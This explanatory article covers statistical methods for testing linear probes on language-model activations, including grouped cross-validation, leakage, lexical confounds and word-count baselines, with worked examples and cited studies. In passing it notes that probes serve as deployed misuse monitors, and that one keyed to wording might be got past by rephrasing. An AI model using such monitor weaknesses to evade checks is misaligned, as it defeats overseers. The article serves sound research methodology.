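# Grouped cross-validation by phrasing in linear probe studies

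## What a linear probe measures, and how wording can stand in for a concept

A linear probe is a simple classifier that predicts a property of a text from a language model's internal activations as the model processes it. If the predictions are accurate, the activations carry information about that property. Guillaume Alain and Yoshua Bengio introduced the technique in 2016, and it is now a common tool of interpretability, the study of what happens inside neural networks. Its main weakness is that when wording correlates with the property, a probe can score close to 100 per cent by detecting words and phrases alone. One safeguard is grouped cross-validation by phrasing, in which the researcher tests the probe only on wordings absent from its training data.

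Researchers use probes to argue that a model represents whether a statement is true, whether a request is harmful, or whether someone is testing it. Probes also serve as monitors that need little compute. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) report in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* that Google has deployed them against misuse in the public versions of its Gemini models. A probe that had learnt only wording would not support claims about what the model represents, and a user might get past it by rephrasing.

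*They Infer What You Meant* (Kwon, 2026) illustrates the difficulty with two messages in which someone shares a birdhouse they have built. One opens with "I don't usually share what I make, but I'm proud of this one." The other opens with "Be blunt, I'd rather hear the flaws now than after I publish." Both end with the same two sentences, which present the birdhouse and add that it works now. The messages are labeled by what the sender wants, which is recognition in the first and evaluation in the second. A probe that tells them apart may be detecting the sender's intention, but it may equally be detecting the word "flaws".

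### Activations, layers and the fitted probe

A language model splits a text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a vector of numbers for each one. These vectors, the input embeddings, are layer 0, where "flaws" has the same vector in every sentence. Each later layer recomputes the vectors using information from other tokens, so the vector for "flaws" comes to depend on the surrounding text. All these vectors are called activations. *What are They Thinking?* (Abdelwahab, Collins and colleagues, 2026) probed models including Llama-3-8B, which has 32 layers above the embeddings and 4,096 numbers in each vector. A probe needs one vector per text, and researchers usually use either the last token's vector or the average over all tokens.

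Call that vector x, and let the label y be 1 for "evaluate" and 0 for "recognise". The usual linear probe is a logistic regression, which turns x into a probability p:

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·x + b))

Here w is a list of weights, one for each number in x, and b is an offset. Fitting the probe means choosing the w and b that make the following sum over the training texts as small as possible, usually with an added penalty on large weights:

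−Σ [ y log p + (1 − y) log(1 − p) ]

The sum grows when the probe gives a high probability to the wrong label. Geometrically, w is a direction in activation space. Tsatsos (2026) notes in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* that a change in x at right angles to w does not change the score.

The researcher fits a separate probe at each layer and plots accuracy against depth. On Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a small open model, Kwon obtained accuracies of 0.74 at layer 6, 0.94 at layer 18 and 1.00 at layer 24, and took the rise as a sign that the model computes the intention as it processes the message. Kwon also ran a deliberately flawed version in which each class had distinctive openings and no phrasings were held out. That probe scored 1.00 at every layer. A curve that starts high and stays flat therefore suggests that the wording alone gives away the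 label.

A rise in probe accuracy across layers is weaker evidence than it looks, particularly when the probe uses the last token. At layer 0 that token's vector contains nothing about the rest of the text, so the probe starts near chance. Abdelwahab and colleagues found this for four concepts, including ambition. But when they averaged the layer-0 vectors of all the tokens, the ambition probe reached 87 per cent before the model had done any computation on the context. Information about words also moves between positions. Kunz and Kuhlmann (2020), in *Classifier Probes May Just Learn from Linear Context Features*, trained a classifier to name the next word in a sentence from the vector of the current one. In BERT, an early language model, accuracy rose from about 12 per cent at layer 0 to 62 per cent at layer 3. A last-token probe can therefore improve through the early layers merely because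 information about a telltale word has reached the last token.

### Scoring a probe on texts outside its training data

According to *Cross-validation*, a documentation page for the widely used machine-learning library scikit-learn, a classifier that just repeated the labels of its training examples would score perfectly on them and be useless on anything else. Linear probes are especially prone to this problem because a linear classifier can fit almost any labelling, even a random one, when the vectors have more dimensions than there are examples. Kwon's main experiment had only 120 messages. Researchers therefore fit the probe on a training set and score it on a separate test set.

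With little data, one test set gives a noisy score. K-fold cross-validation makes better use of the examples. The researcher divides them into k parts, called folds, fits the probe on all folds but one, scores it on the remaining fold, and repeats until every fold has served as the test set. With 100 texts and k = 5, the researcher fits five probes, each on 80 texts, scores each on the other 20, and reports the average of the five scores.

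That score is often accuracy, the share of correct predictions. Chance accuracy is 50 per cent when two classes are equally large, but if 90 per cent of requests are harmless, a classifier that labels every request "harmless" is 90 per cent accurate. AUROC avoids this problem because its chance value is 0.5 whatever the balance of the classes. It is the probability that a randomly chosen positive example scores above a randomly chosen negative one. If two positive texts score 0.9 and 0.6, and two negative texts score 0.7 and 0.2, the positive text scores higher in three of the four possible pairings, so the AUROC is 0.75.

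A probe can also score above 0.50 by luck when the test set is small. To measure this effect, Kwon shuffled the labels ten times and refitted the probe each time. The highest score from these shuffled-label probes was between 0.56 and 0.61, depending on the layer, so a score of 0.60 from a real probe would have been very weak evidence.

### Control tasks and selectivity

Hewitt and Liang (2019) had earlier trained probes on meaningless labels in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, to test whether a probe finds structure in the activations or has enough capacity to learn the task by itself. They used part-of-speech tagging, in which the probe labels each word as a noun, a verb and so on. For the control task, they gave every word in the vocabulary a random tag and kept that tag wherever the word occurred, so a probe could learn the labels only by memorising them word by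 word. They defined selectivity as accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control task.

On the language model ELMo, a linear probe scored 97.2 on the real task and 71.2 on the control task, for a selectivity of 26.0. A probe with one hidden layer scored about the same on the real task, 97.3, but 92.8 on the control task's random tags, for a selectivity of only 4.5. This was a strong argument for keeping probes simple. Control tasks are still standard. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, an interpretability survey by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), lists them first among its requirements for probing studies, and *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) applies the same subtraction to AUROC.

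Random-label controls do not help much with wording, however. Kunz and Kuhlmann objected that random targets test only a probe's capacity to memorise, and cannot rule out that it succeeds on the real task by using the identity of nearby words. Shuffling the labels in the birdhouse messages breaks the label's link to both the sender's intention and the word "flaws", so the probe drops to chance whichever one it was using. In the experiment by Abdelwahab and colleagues, accuracy fell to about 50 per cent at all layers when they randomised the labels, although averaged word embeddings alone had been enough for 87 per cent on ambition. A large gap between real and random labels shows that something in the texts predicts the label, but not whether it is the concept or the wording.

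### The bag-of-words baseline

A more direct check is to train a classifier on the words alone, without activations. A bag-of-words baseline counts how often each vocabulary word occurs in each text, then fits a logistic regression to those counts. The counts omit word order, so "This is the first document" and "Is this the first document?" produce identical vectors, as scikit-learn's *Feature extraction* illustrates. Some studies add counts of adjacent word pairs to recover a little of the order.

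Most studies replace raw counts with TF-IDF weights, short for term frequency times inverse document frequency, which play down words that occur in many texts. In scikit-learn's default version, the weight of a word t in a text is its count there multiplied by

idf(t) = ln[(1 + n) / (1 + df(t))] + 1

where n is the number of texts and df(t) is the number that contain t. The library then rescales each vector to length one. For a collection of just two texts, "List the flaws in the birdhouse" and "Praise the birdhouse", the vectors are:

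| | birdhouse | flaws | in | list | praise | the |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "List the flaws…", counts | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| "Praise the…", counts | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| "List the flaws…", TF-IDF | 0.30 | 0.43 | 0.43 | 0.43 | 0 | 0.61 |
| "Praise the…", TF-IDF | 0.50 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.70 | 0.50 |

In the second text "praise" and "birdhouse" each occur once, but "praise" gets the larger weight because only one of the texts contains it.

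*Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) counts a probe as evidence of information inside the model only if it beats both a TF-IDF classifier and the policy of always guessing the larger class. *From Encoding to Generation* (2026) reports a probe that identifies emotions with 63.6 per cent accuracy, where chance is 10 per cent. TF-IDF reached 54.6 per cent on the same test set and a probe on the input embeddings reached 54.5, so word choice alone could account for some 45 of the 54 points above chance. How well TF-IDF performs depends heavily on the concept. In *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026), it achieved an AUROC of 0.90 to 0.98 on toxic language and jailbreaks (attempts to talk a model out of its safety rules), which can largely be identified from slurs and stock phrases. On sentiment it achieved 0.83, against 0.97 for a classifier on activations, because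 counting words misses the meaning of phrases such as "not bad".

A probe that only matches the word-count baseline may still be responding to the concept, but the dataset cannot show that. Even a probe that beats the baseline may be responding to vocabulary, because a word count treats "flaws" and "faults" as unrelated, while a model's input embeddings probably place them close together. A probe at layer 0, averaged over all tokens, is therefore the stricter test.

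### Leakage and lexical confounds

Two different faults let wording inflate a probe's score, and they call for different remedies.

Leakage is a fault in the split between training and test data. Kwon's 120 messages contain only eight phrasings of each intention, so the "Be blunt" opening recurs with several different objects. A row split, which assigns messages at random, will usually put some of these messages in the training set and others in the test set. The probe can then label a test message by an opening that also appeared in training. A grouped split prevents this by keeping all messages that share a phrasing in the same set.

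Leakage usually raises a probe's measured accuracy, but it can also lower it. Yen (2026), in *Decomposition-Induced Context-Memory Conflict*, used question-answering data in which every example has two nearly identical versions with opposite labels, one where the passage contradicts the usual answer and one where it does not. Under a row split, the training set often contained the other version of a test text, with the opposite label, and accuracy at layer 8 fell to 0.244, far below chance. When both versions were kept on the same side of the split, accuracy was 0.56. The probe was almost uninformative, but leakage had produced a score that looked like a strong effect in the wrong direction.

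A lexical confound is a fault in the texts themselves. Suppose no opening occurs twice in the dataset, but every sender who wants an evaluation mentions "flaws" and no other sender does. A grouped split does not remove this confound, because the word also appears in the held-out phrasings. A bag-of-words baseline on the same grouped folds exposes it. On a row split, leakage would also raise the baseline's score, which would then reflect both faults. Kwon's baseline scored 0.48 on held-out phrasings, which is chance, so the words that marked an intention in seven phrasings did not mark it in the eighth.

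To remove a confound after detecting it, the researcher has to change the texts so that the suspicious words occur in both classes. XSTest, a set of prompts that Tsatsos used to train probes for harmful requests, pairs "How can I kill a Python process?" with "How can I kill a person?" *When Probing Accuracy Saturates, Fragility Resolves* (2026) similarly keeps the morally loaded verb the same in both halves of every moral judgement pair, so that only the context differs.

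This kind of matching has limits. Kwon noticed that the openings asking for evaluation contained an instruction ("be blunt") while the others did not, and wrote a new version in which both classes contained one. This removed that difference, but the bag-of-words baseline rose to 0.69 because a request for celebration needs words of celebration. The probe still scored 0.90 to 1.00 across four models. The baseline reached 0.79 for a contrast between people who want to vent and people who want a solution, and Kwon concluded that some intentions cannot be separated from their vocabulary even in principle. Rewriting cannot bring the baseline down to chance for such concepts, so the case for the probe has to rest on how far it exceeds the baseline.

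## Splitting by row and splitting by phrasing: a worked example

Leakage and lexical confounds are easiest to tell apart in a dataset with meaningless labels, because a high score must then come from the wording or from luck.

This example uses 20 phrasings, each a sentence with a gap, such as "Could you explain how ___ works?" and "My sister asked me about ___ and I had no answer." The gap is filled with one of 30 topics, such as tides, sourdough and mortgages. Combining every phrasing with every topic gives 600 rows. Ten phrasings chosen at random are labeled positive and the other ten negative, and all 30 rows of a phrasing share its label. This is a control task like Hewitt and Liang's, except that they assigned random tags to words instead of random labels to phrasings.

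A five-fold row split puts 120 random rows in each test fold and leaves 480 for training. On average, 6 of a phrasing's 30 rows land in the test fold and 24 stay in the training set, all with the same label. A probe that recognises phrasings can therefore score near 100 per cent on arbitrary labels. So can a bag-of-words baseline, as long as the phrasings differ in their words.

A five-fold grouped split holds out four whole phrasings at a time, two of each label. The labels of the other 16 carry no information about these four, so the expected score, averaged over many sets of coin tosses, is 50 per cent. In any one dataset, the probe will tend to give all 30 rows of a held-out phrasing the same label, so the score depends on about 20 guesses and has a standard deviation of 0.5/√20, or 11 percentage points. A grouped score of 70 per cent or more would occur by chance in roughly 6 per cent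 of such datasets.

With real labels, models usually keep part of their performance on unfamiliar phrasing. *Cycle-Consistent Neural Explanation of Formal Verification Certificates* (2026) describes a small model, not a probe, that turns the output of verification software into explanations. Each category of input had four templates. The model's soundness score was 90.0 per cent on familiar templates and 82.4 per cent when the researchers trained it on three templates and tested it on the fourth.

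### Why a linear probe can recognise twenty phrasings

A linear probe divides activation space with a hyperplane, which is a line in two dimensions, a plane in three, and the equivalent flat surface in more. In a space with thousands of dimensions, even a probe this simple can memorise 20 arbitrary labels.

Three points in a plane that don't all lie on one line can be labelled positive or negative in eight ways, and for each of the eight some straight line separates the positives from the negatives. No set of four points in a plane allows this for all 16 labellings. Burges (1998), in *A Tutorial on Support Vector Machines for Pattern Recognition*, proves the general rule that hyperplanes can separate N points under every labelling exactly when the points are affinely independent, meaning that the N − 1 vectors from one of them to the others are linearly independent. In d dimensions, at most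 d + 1 points can meet this condition. Llama-3-8B has 4,096 numbers in each activation vector, so the limit is 4,097 points, far more than 20 phrasings. There are 184,756 ways to choose which ten phrasings are positive, and if the phrasings' vectors are affinely independent, some hyperplane separates the positives from the negatives for each choice.

Fitting 20 points is not quite enough, because the probe must also ignore the topic. Suppose, as a simplification, that the vector of a row is the sum of a phrasing part pᵢ and a topic part tⱼ. A probe with weights w and offset b labels every row correctly if

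w · (pᵢ + t₁) + b = +1 or −1, according to the label of phrasing i (20 equations)

w · (tⱼ − t₁) = 0, for each of the other topics j (29 equations)

The first set of equations fixes the answer for each phrasing on one topic, and the second makes the answer the same on all the other topics. Together they make 49 linear equations in 4,097 unknowns, which have a solution unless linear dependencies among the phrasing and topic vectors make the equations inconsistent. Real activations are not exact sums, but there are far more unknowns than equations.

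The algebra shows only that such a probe exists, but logistic regression is likely to find something close to it. In the training rows, only the phrasing predicts the label, and each phrasing appears with about 24 different topics, so the topic's influence averages out. The same reasoning applies to word counts, since 20 sentences usually contain many more than 20 distinct words.

### The grouped procedure

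The steps below assume that phrasing is the right thing to group by.

1. Give every row a group identifier, here the number of its phrasing. Versions that differ only in punctuation or a greeting belong to the same group.
2. Divide the groups, not the rows, into folds, and balance the labels in each fold as far as possible. In the example each fold gets two positive and two negative phrasings. Scikit-learn has a function for this, StratifiedGroupKFold.
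3. Using the training folds alone, fit everything that depends on the data. This includes the means and standard deviations for scaling, the vocabulary and its TF-IDF weights, the strength of the penalty and the choice of layer.
4. Run the bag-of-words baseline on the same folds.
5. Score each held-out phrasing separately, and report the spread of these scores along with their mean.

Laubrock (2026), in *Represented but misread*, used almost exactly this procedure to test whether language models represent the difference between German texts written by people and by AI. Each group contained a human text and all the AI texts derived from it, and ten-fold cross-validation held out whole groups. Within each training set, a second grouped cross-validation chose the penalty. Laubrock took one shortcut by fitting the scaling on the whole training set before this inner cross-validation, so the inner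 validation rows influenced the scaling. Repeating the analysis on short chat messages without the shortcut changed the probes' sensitivity, where 0 is chance, by −0.03 on average, and the largest change was −0.20. The outer test folds did not influence any step in either version.

Choosing the layer on the test folds would do more damage. If we fitted the coin-toss probe at 32 layers and the grouped scores were independent, the best score would average about 73 per cent. Neighbouring layers give similar results, so the real inflation is smaller, but it always favours the probe. When comparing models, Laubrock avoided this search by fixing the layer at two thirds of the network's depth. Another option is to choose the layer by inner grouped cross-validation. Yen warns against using a row split for this, because leakage distorts the scores used to rank the layers.

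The baseline should also be strong. Laubrock ran four baselines: one on words and word pairs, one on sequences of two to four characters, one on 14 surface statistics such as text length and punctuation, and a probe on the averaged input embeddings. Tsatsos also tried several text-only classifiers on the same folds as the probe. The best used sequences of characters within words, which can pick up endings and fragments that a list of whole words misses. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* defines the probe's contribution as its peak accuracy minus that of the strongest baseline. This measure is sensible if the peak layer was chosen without the test data. Otherwise it favors the probe, because the probe's score is the best of many layers and the baseline's is the best of only a few classifiers.

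A shuffled-label check can hide leakage if the researcher shuffles the wrong units. If the 600 labels are shuffled row by row, the 24 training rows of a phrasing carry a mixture of labels, so even a row split gives about 50 per cent and the leakage does not show. Shuffling the labels phrasing by phrasing recreates the coin-toss dataset, on which a row split still gives nearly 100 per cent. Laubrock's groups contained both human and AI texts, so the appropriate check was to shuffle labels within each group.

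### Leaving out one phrasing at a time

With only 20 phrasings, holding out one at a time and training on the other 19 keeps as much training data as possible, but it can push a useless classifier's score far below chance.

When a positive phrasing is left out, nine positive and ten negative phrasings remain for training. A classifier that finds no signal in the texts does best on its training data by always predicting the more common label, so it predicts "negative" and gets all 30 test rows wrong. When a negative phrasing is left out, the more common label is "positive", and the classifier again gets every test row wrong. Its accuracy over the 20 rounds is 0 per cent. If the classifier instead outputs the share of positives in its training data, every positive row scores 9/19 (0.47) and every negative row scores 10/19 (0.53). Every positive row then ranks below every negative row, so the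 pooled AUROC is also 0.

Austin, Pe'er and Korem (2024), in *Distributional bias compromises leave-one-out cross-validation*, measured how much this affects ordinary classifiers. They generated random features and random labels, for which a fair test should give an AUROC of 0.5. Logistic regression averaged 0.23, while random forests, which depend less on the average label, scored 0.48. Across 49 public datasets of real data, the median AUROC of logistic regression rose from 0.74 to 0.81 after they corrected for the effect, and the AUROC on several datasets rose from 0 to at least 0.4.

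The researcher can correct this bias by keeping the same balance of training labels in every round. With the 20 phrasings, one way is to leave out one positive and one negative phrasing together. In simulations by Austin and colleagues, leaving out balanced pairs of examples brought the average back to 0.50. Alternatively, the researcher can leave out a single phrasing and drop a random one with the opposite label from the training set, which leaves nine of each. Larger folds reduce the bias but don't remove it. If a fold of four phrasings has three positives, the other 16 contain seven positives and nine negatives, so the training majority is still the opposite of the held-out majority. Step 2 balances the folds for this reason.

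A score well below chance is therefore a sign of a problem with the test, not evidence that the model represents the concept backwards.

### A cue word in every positive phrasing

The next version of the example keeps the same split but adds the word "honestly" to each of the ten positive phrasings and to none of the negative ones. The sentences still have nothing else in common, and the labels are still arbitrary.

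In each round of the grouped split, the training set contains eight positive phrasings (240 rows) that include "honestly" and eight negative phrasings that don't. The two held-out positive phrasings are new to the probe, but they also include the word. The probe and the bag-of-words baseline both score near 100 per cent.

The split has worked as intended, since no phrasing appears on both sides, but it does not reveal the confound. Shuffling the labels by phrasing does not reveal it either, because this also breaks the link between "honestly" and the labels. The confound shows in the baseline's score and in its weights, where "honestly" will have by far the largest weight.

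If the ten positive phrasings instead each used a different word with a similar meaning, such as "honestly", "frankly" and "truthfully", a word-count classifier's accuracy would fall to about chance on the held-out phrasings, and detecting the cue would require a layer-0 probe.

### Reading the four scores together

Scoring a probe and a word-count baseline on both a row split and a grouped split gives four numbers. The values below are illustrative percentages for two classes of equal size.

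| Probe, row split | Probe, grouped | Word counts, row split | Word counts, grouped | What the scores support |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 50 | 100 | 50 | Leakage. Both classifiers recognise phrasings, and there is no evidence for the concept. |
| 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | A lexical confound, or a concept tied to its vocabulary. The dataset cannot separate the two. |
| 100 | 100 | 100 | 50 | The activations carry something that extends to new phrasings and that individual words do not supply. A layer-0 probe should rule out synonyms. |
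| 100 | 90 | 100 | 70 | Vocabulary could explain part of the score. The case for the concept rests on the 20-point margin. |
| 100 | 70 | 100 | 50 | Leakage inflated the row score. The 20 points above chance may be the concept or, with few phrasings, luck. |
| 100 | 50 | 100 | 90 | Words predict the label in new phrasings but the probe misses them, perhaps because of too little training data or a poor choice of layer or token. |
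| 25 | 50 | 25 | 50 | Near-copies with opposite labels on the two sides of the row split. |
| 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 | No sign of the concept in a linear probe, which does not prove that the model lacks it. |

Comparing the two grouped scores gives evidence about whether the concept is there. The row-split columns do not settle this, because a probe can score 100 per cent on a row split in almost any of these situations. However, the drop from row to grouped score measures how much the probe gained from familiar phrasings.

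Real results rarely match a line of the table exactly. In *From Encoding to Generation*, the emotion probe's 9-point lead over TF-IDF resembles the line with a 20-point margin, although both scores come from a single split of the data. The paper's shuffled-label control scored 10.6 per cent, which TF-IDF would have beaten nearly as easily as the probe did.

The baseline can also do worse than the probe on data from other sources. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025) trained a probe and a word-statistics classifier on synthetic conversations, then tested both on separate datasets. Even the best of several versions of the word classifier did significantly worse than the probe. Testing on a separate dataset is a stronger form of grouping, because topics and style change along with the phrasings.

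Whether a high baseline is a problem depends on the researcher's claim. Laubrock found that word-based classifiers and probes both separated human from AI texts well. This would have weakened a claim that the models had an abstract concept of authorship. But the actual claim was that the activations contain the information and the models' own answers fail to use it, which the baseline's success does not contradict.

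### Grouping by phrasing and grouping by item

A grouped split protects only against a probe recognising the feature used to form the groups. In the coin-toss dataset, a researcher could have grouped by item, which here means topic, instead of by phrasing. Each fold would then hold out six topics in all 20 phrasings. The training set would still contain 24 rows of every phrasing, so the probe could recognise the phrasings and would again score near 100 per cent on meaningless labels.

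The choice of groups depends on which rows must share a label. In the birdhouse example, messages with the same phrasing share a label, so a probe can use familiar phrasings to predict it, and the researcher should hold out whole phrasings. In other datasets, all phrasings of the same item share a label. For example, a dataset might contain 30 factual statements, 15 of them false, each in 20 phrasings. If "Sydney is the capital of Australia" is in the training set with the label "false", a probe can recognise Sydney and Australia in a reworded test sentence without representing truth at all. The researcher should therefore hold out whole statements, including all their phrasings.

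Sorokoletova, Giarrusso and colleagues (2026), in *Metaphor Is Not All Attention Needs*, trained a linear probe to tell poems from prose. They used about 1,200 prose prompts and a version of each that a language model had rewritten as a poem. The probe's input was 72 numbers summarising the probed model's attention (how much weight it gave to different parts of the prompt) rather than its activations. They grouped by item, using the original prompt's identifier, so the prose and verse versions of a request always fell on the same side of the split. Accuracy was 98.5 per cent.

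In that study, the two versions of each request had opposite labels, so recognising the subject would have misled the probe if only one version had been in the training set. Grouping by item removed this risk but did not vary the style of the poems, which all came from one model following one set of instructions and examples. The poems were also 3.3 times as long as the prose on average. The 98.5 per cent applies to poems of this style and length. To test whether the probe recognised poetry in general, Sorokoletova and colleagues would also have had to hold out styles or authors.

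The item used for grouping can be something other than a prompt. *Temporal Flattening in LLM-Generated Text* (Cao, Go and colleagues, 2026) compared how human and language-model writing changes over the years, and grouped its folds by author. *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* (2026) sorted constructed scenarios into eight types of setting and held out one type at a time, which is a broader grouping than by single scenario. It also trained separate probes for Chinese and English, because a held-out scenario's translation in the training set would have been a near-copy of it.

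Both groupings are necessary when the probe could benefit from familiar phrasings and from familiar items, when the claim is about new wordings of new content, or when one kind of group is nested inside the other. *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (Qiu, 2026) describes such nesting in GSM-Symbolic, a benchmark that fills mathematical word problems with different names and numbers. Its 250 templates come from 100 original questions, with up to three templates per question at different levels of difficulty. Qiu first split the templates within each level, so no template was on both sides. But the smaller side contained templates from about 35 questions, most of which also had templates on the larger side. Redoing the split by question left the main result unchanged but lowered a noisier estimate from 0.42 to 0.28. Part of that drop may have occurred because the corrected split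 left fewer questions to estimate from.

Holding out both phrasings and topics leaves fewer rows for training and testing in each round. Suppose the researcher holds out four of the 20 phrasings and six of the 30 topics. The test set is the 24 rows that combine a held-out phrasing with a held-out topic, and the training set is the 384 rows that contain neither. The researcher has to drop the other 192 rows from that round because each contains either a held-out phrasing or a held-out topic, but not both. Testing all 600 rows once takes 25 rounds, one for each pairing of a phrasing fold with a topic fold.

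### Lexical splits in earlier work on word relations

The same trade-off appeared a decade ago in research on word relations. Classifiers had to decide whether one word implies another, as "cat" implies "animal", using a pair of word vectors built from the contexts in which each word occurs. In *Do Supervised Distributional Methods Really Learn Lexical Inference Relations?*, Levy, Remus and colleagues (2015) suspected that such classifiers were simply memorising words, which they called lexical memorisation. For example, a classifier that has seen many positive pairs ending in "animal" can accept any pair ending in "animal".

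To test the idea, they trained a classifier on only the identity of the second word in each pair. With a random split of BLESS, a dataset of about 14,500 pairs, it had an F1 score (a combined measure of precision and recall) of 0.960. Adding the context vectors did not improve the score. They then divided the vocabulary into training words and test words and kept only pairs whose two words were in the same group, which discarded about half of each dataset. The best F1 score on BLESS fell to 0.665. The smaller training set may explain some of the fall, but probably not most of it, given how well the classifier had done on the random split from a single word.

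The classifiers still did not detect the relation under the new split. When Levy and colleagues gave them mismatched pairs such as "banana" and "animal", they accepted these almost as often as true pairs. Because they could no longer use memorised words, they relied on whether the second word looked like the name of a category. Like "honestly" in the coin-toss example, this cue also predicts the label in new groups, so holding out words could not remove it.

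Roller and Erk (2016), in *Relations such as Hypernymy*, found a less wasteful way to keep training and test words apart. They divided the first words of the pairs into 20 folds. For each fold, they tested on the pairs beginning with its words and trained only on pairs that shared no word with the test set. Every pair was tested exactly once, but the size of the training set varied a great deal between folds. They chose the classifier's settings on a separate validation fold, which also shared no words with the training or test pairs. They used 20 folds partly because the results from a single split of the vocabulary could change considerably with the random seed.

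### Counting phrasings rather than rows

Results vary like this because the number of independent cases is closer to the number of groups than to the number of rows. Suppose that a grouped split of 600 rows, this time with real labels, gives an average accuracy of 0.75, and that accuracy varies across the 20 phrasings with a standard deviation of 0.25. The standard error of the average is

0.25 / √20 = 0.056

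Treating the rows as 600 independent trials would give

√(0.75 × 0.25 / 600) = 0.018

The corresponding 95 per cent intervals run from about 0.64 to 0.86 and from about 0.72 to 0.78. A researcher who used the narrower interval could easily report a difference between two layers, or between the probe and the baseline, that would reverse with another set of phrasings.

Survey statisticians describe the loss with the design effect, the factor by which grouping multiplies the variance of an average. For groups of m rows it is

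1 + (m − 1)ρ

where ρ, the intraclass correlation, measures how alike the results are within a group. It is 0 if rows of the same phrasing are no more alike than other rows, and 1 if the probe gets each phrasing either entirely right or entirely wrong. In the example the variance is ten times what independent rows would give, so with m = 30, ρ is 0.31. The 600 rows are worth about 60 independent ones. If ρ were 1 they would be worth 20.

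Qiu measured the same effect in benchmark scores, where ρ can be much higher. The standard deviation of a model's score on 100 GSM-Symbolic problems was 2.7 percentage points when each problem came from a different template, and 9.2 points when the problems came from 10 templates with 10 variants each. With 10 templates, 95 per cent intervals that treated the problems as independent contained the true score 51 per cent of the time.

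A common remedy is to resample whole groups, a method called the grouped bootstrap. Laubrock drew 1,000 to 2,000 random samples of groups with replacement, recalculated the result for each sample, and took the interval from the spread of the results. This method keeps the items in each group together, but it is unreliable with very few groups because it can only reuse the variation among them. In Qiu's test with 10 templates, it raised coverage from 51 to 85 per cent, still below the target of 95. One of Laubrock's three collections has 103 newspaper passages from only 14 articles, so its intervals may also be unreliable.

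Cross-validation folds share most of their training data, so their scores are not fully independent, and even a standard error calculated over phrasings is approximate. Tsatsos avoided this problem in one test by training each probe once, on all 450 XSTest prompts, and scoring it on a separate set of prompts.

By the same arithmetic, adding phrasings would reduce the standard error more than adding topics. If the researcher in the example wrote 270 more topics, for 6,000 rows in all, the standard error would fall only from 0.056 to 0.054. Writing 20 more phrasings and keeping the original 30 topics would lower it to 0.040 with 1,200 rows.

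## Preference probes tested on near-copies of their training data

Kirin (2026), in *Reading Human Preference from Looped Transformer Internal States*, reports that leakage inflated one probe's accuracy by about 23 points and pushed another's far below chance in the same experiment. The paper is in its third version, which corrects the first two.

Kirin studied whether a model's activations show which of two replies a person preferred. The data came from HH-RLHF, a collection published by the AI company Anthropic. Each pair consists of two conversations that are identical up to the last reply, and a person has chosen the better last reply. The model, Ouro-2.6B-Thinking, did not judge the replies itself. It runs its 48 layers four times for every token, and after each pass, called a loop, Kirin averaged the activations over the text to get a vector of 2,048 numbers.

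Version 1 reported on two linear probes. The first used the difference between the two replies' vectors and picked the preferred reply 84.5 per cent of the time. The second labelled one reply at a time as "preferred" or "rejected" and was right only 21.75 per cent of the time, although guessing would give 50. Kirin concluded from this gap that the model represents preference mainly as a comparison between replies, not as a property of each one.

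Both figures came from splitting the data by row. In the later versions, Kirin kept the two replies of a pair on the same side of the split, and most of the gap disappeared. The table gives accuracies in per cent.

| Probe | Version 1, split by row | Version 2, split by pair | Version 3, split by pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference between two replies | 84.5 | 56.5 | 61.5 |
| One reply at a time | 21.75 | 54.2 | 54.9 |

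Version 3's figures are for the last loop. Version 2's combined all four loops, and the corrected accuracies for that combination are 60.6 and 54.3 per cent.

The difference probe did worse in version 2 because of an unrelated mistake. Kirin's program cut off every conversation after 384 tokens, but the two conversations in a pair differ only at the end. In 615 of the 8,000 test pairs, the cut removed everything that differed, and another 34 pairs were already identical. For all 649, the difference vector was zero, so the probe's score was also zero, which the scoring rule counted as an error. Version 3 keeps the end of each conversation and gives half credit for ties.

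Version 1 also reported 95.2 per cent accuracy for a larger, nonlinear classifier, but position bias, not leakage, inflated that figure. The test always showed the preferred reply first, and the classifier had learned to favour whichever reply came first. When Kirin scores every pair in both orders, the classifier's accuracy is 64.7 per cent.

### The conclusion that Kirin withdrew

Version 3 withdraws the evidence that the model stores preference as a comparison. Part of the original 63-point gap arose because the probes did different tasks: the difference probe chose between two replies, while the other labelled single replies. To compare them fairly, Kirin used the single-reply probe to score both replies in each pair and picked the one with the higher score. This method was correct for 60.8 per cent of pairs, compared with 61.5 per cent for the difference probe. The 95 per cent interval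 for the gap is −0.2 to 1.7 points.

Linear probes could not have settled the question even without leakage. If a and b are the vectors of the two replies, the difference probe computes

w · (a − b) = w · a − w · b

This amounts to scoring each reply and subtracting one score from the other, which is also how the single-reply probe ranks a pair. The two probes differ only in how Kirin trained them.

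To test whether the model represents preference as a comparison, Kirin trained two small nonlinear networks on the same pairs. One scored each reply separately and reached 64.9 per cent. The other received both replies at once, so its score could depend on how they relate, and it reached 65.6 per cent. The interval for its lead runs from 0.0 to 1.4 points, which counts as unresolved under a rule Kirin set before fitting the networks. In two secondary comparisons, its lead was −0.3 points with all four loops and 0.0 points on a related model. These results leave the question open.

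A weak signal of preference remains. Choosing the longer reply is right in 51.8 per cent of pairs, and a logistic regression on differences in length and vector size is right in 52.9 per cent. The difference probe is 8.6 points more accurate than the regression. But Kirin did not compare the probe with a baseline that uses counts of individual words, so vocabulary could account for some of that lead.

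### Why the difference probe scored too high

For each pair, Version 1 subtracted the rejected reply's vector from the preferred reply's to get Δ, then made one row of +Δ with label 1 and another of −Δ with label 0. Splitting the data by row often put one of these in the training set and the other in the test set.

The probe had no intercept, the offset b in the logistic regression formula, so its score for the second row is

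w · (−Δ) = −(w · Δ)

If the probe gives +Δ a positive score, it gives −Δ a negative score, and both are correct. A probe that has fitted +Δ during training therefore also classifies −Δ correctly. Both rows contribute the same term, log(1 + e^(−w·Δ)), to the training loss, so testing on one is the same as testing on the other.

Kirin presented this symmetry as a safeguard in version 1, since a probe whose score reverses when the replies are swapped cannot favour a reply because of its position. But with the data split by row, the same symmetry made the leak between training and test data complete.

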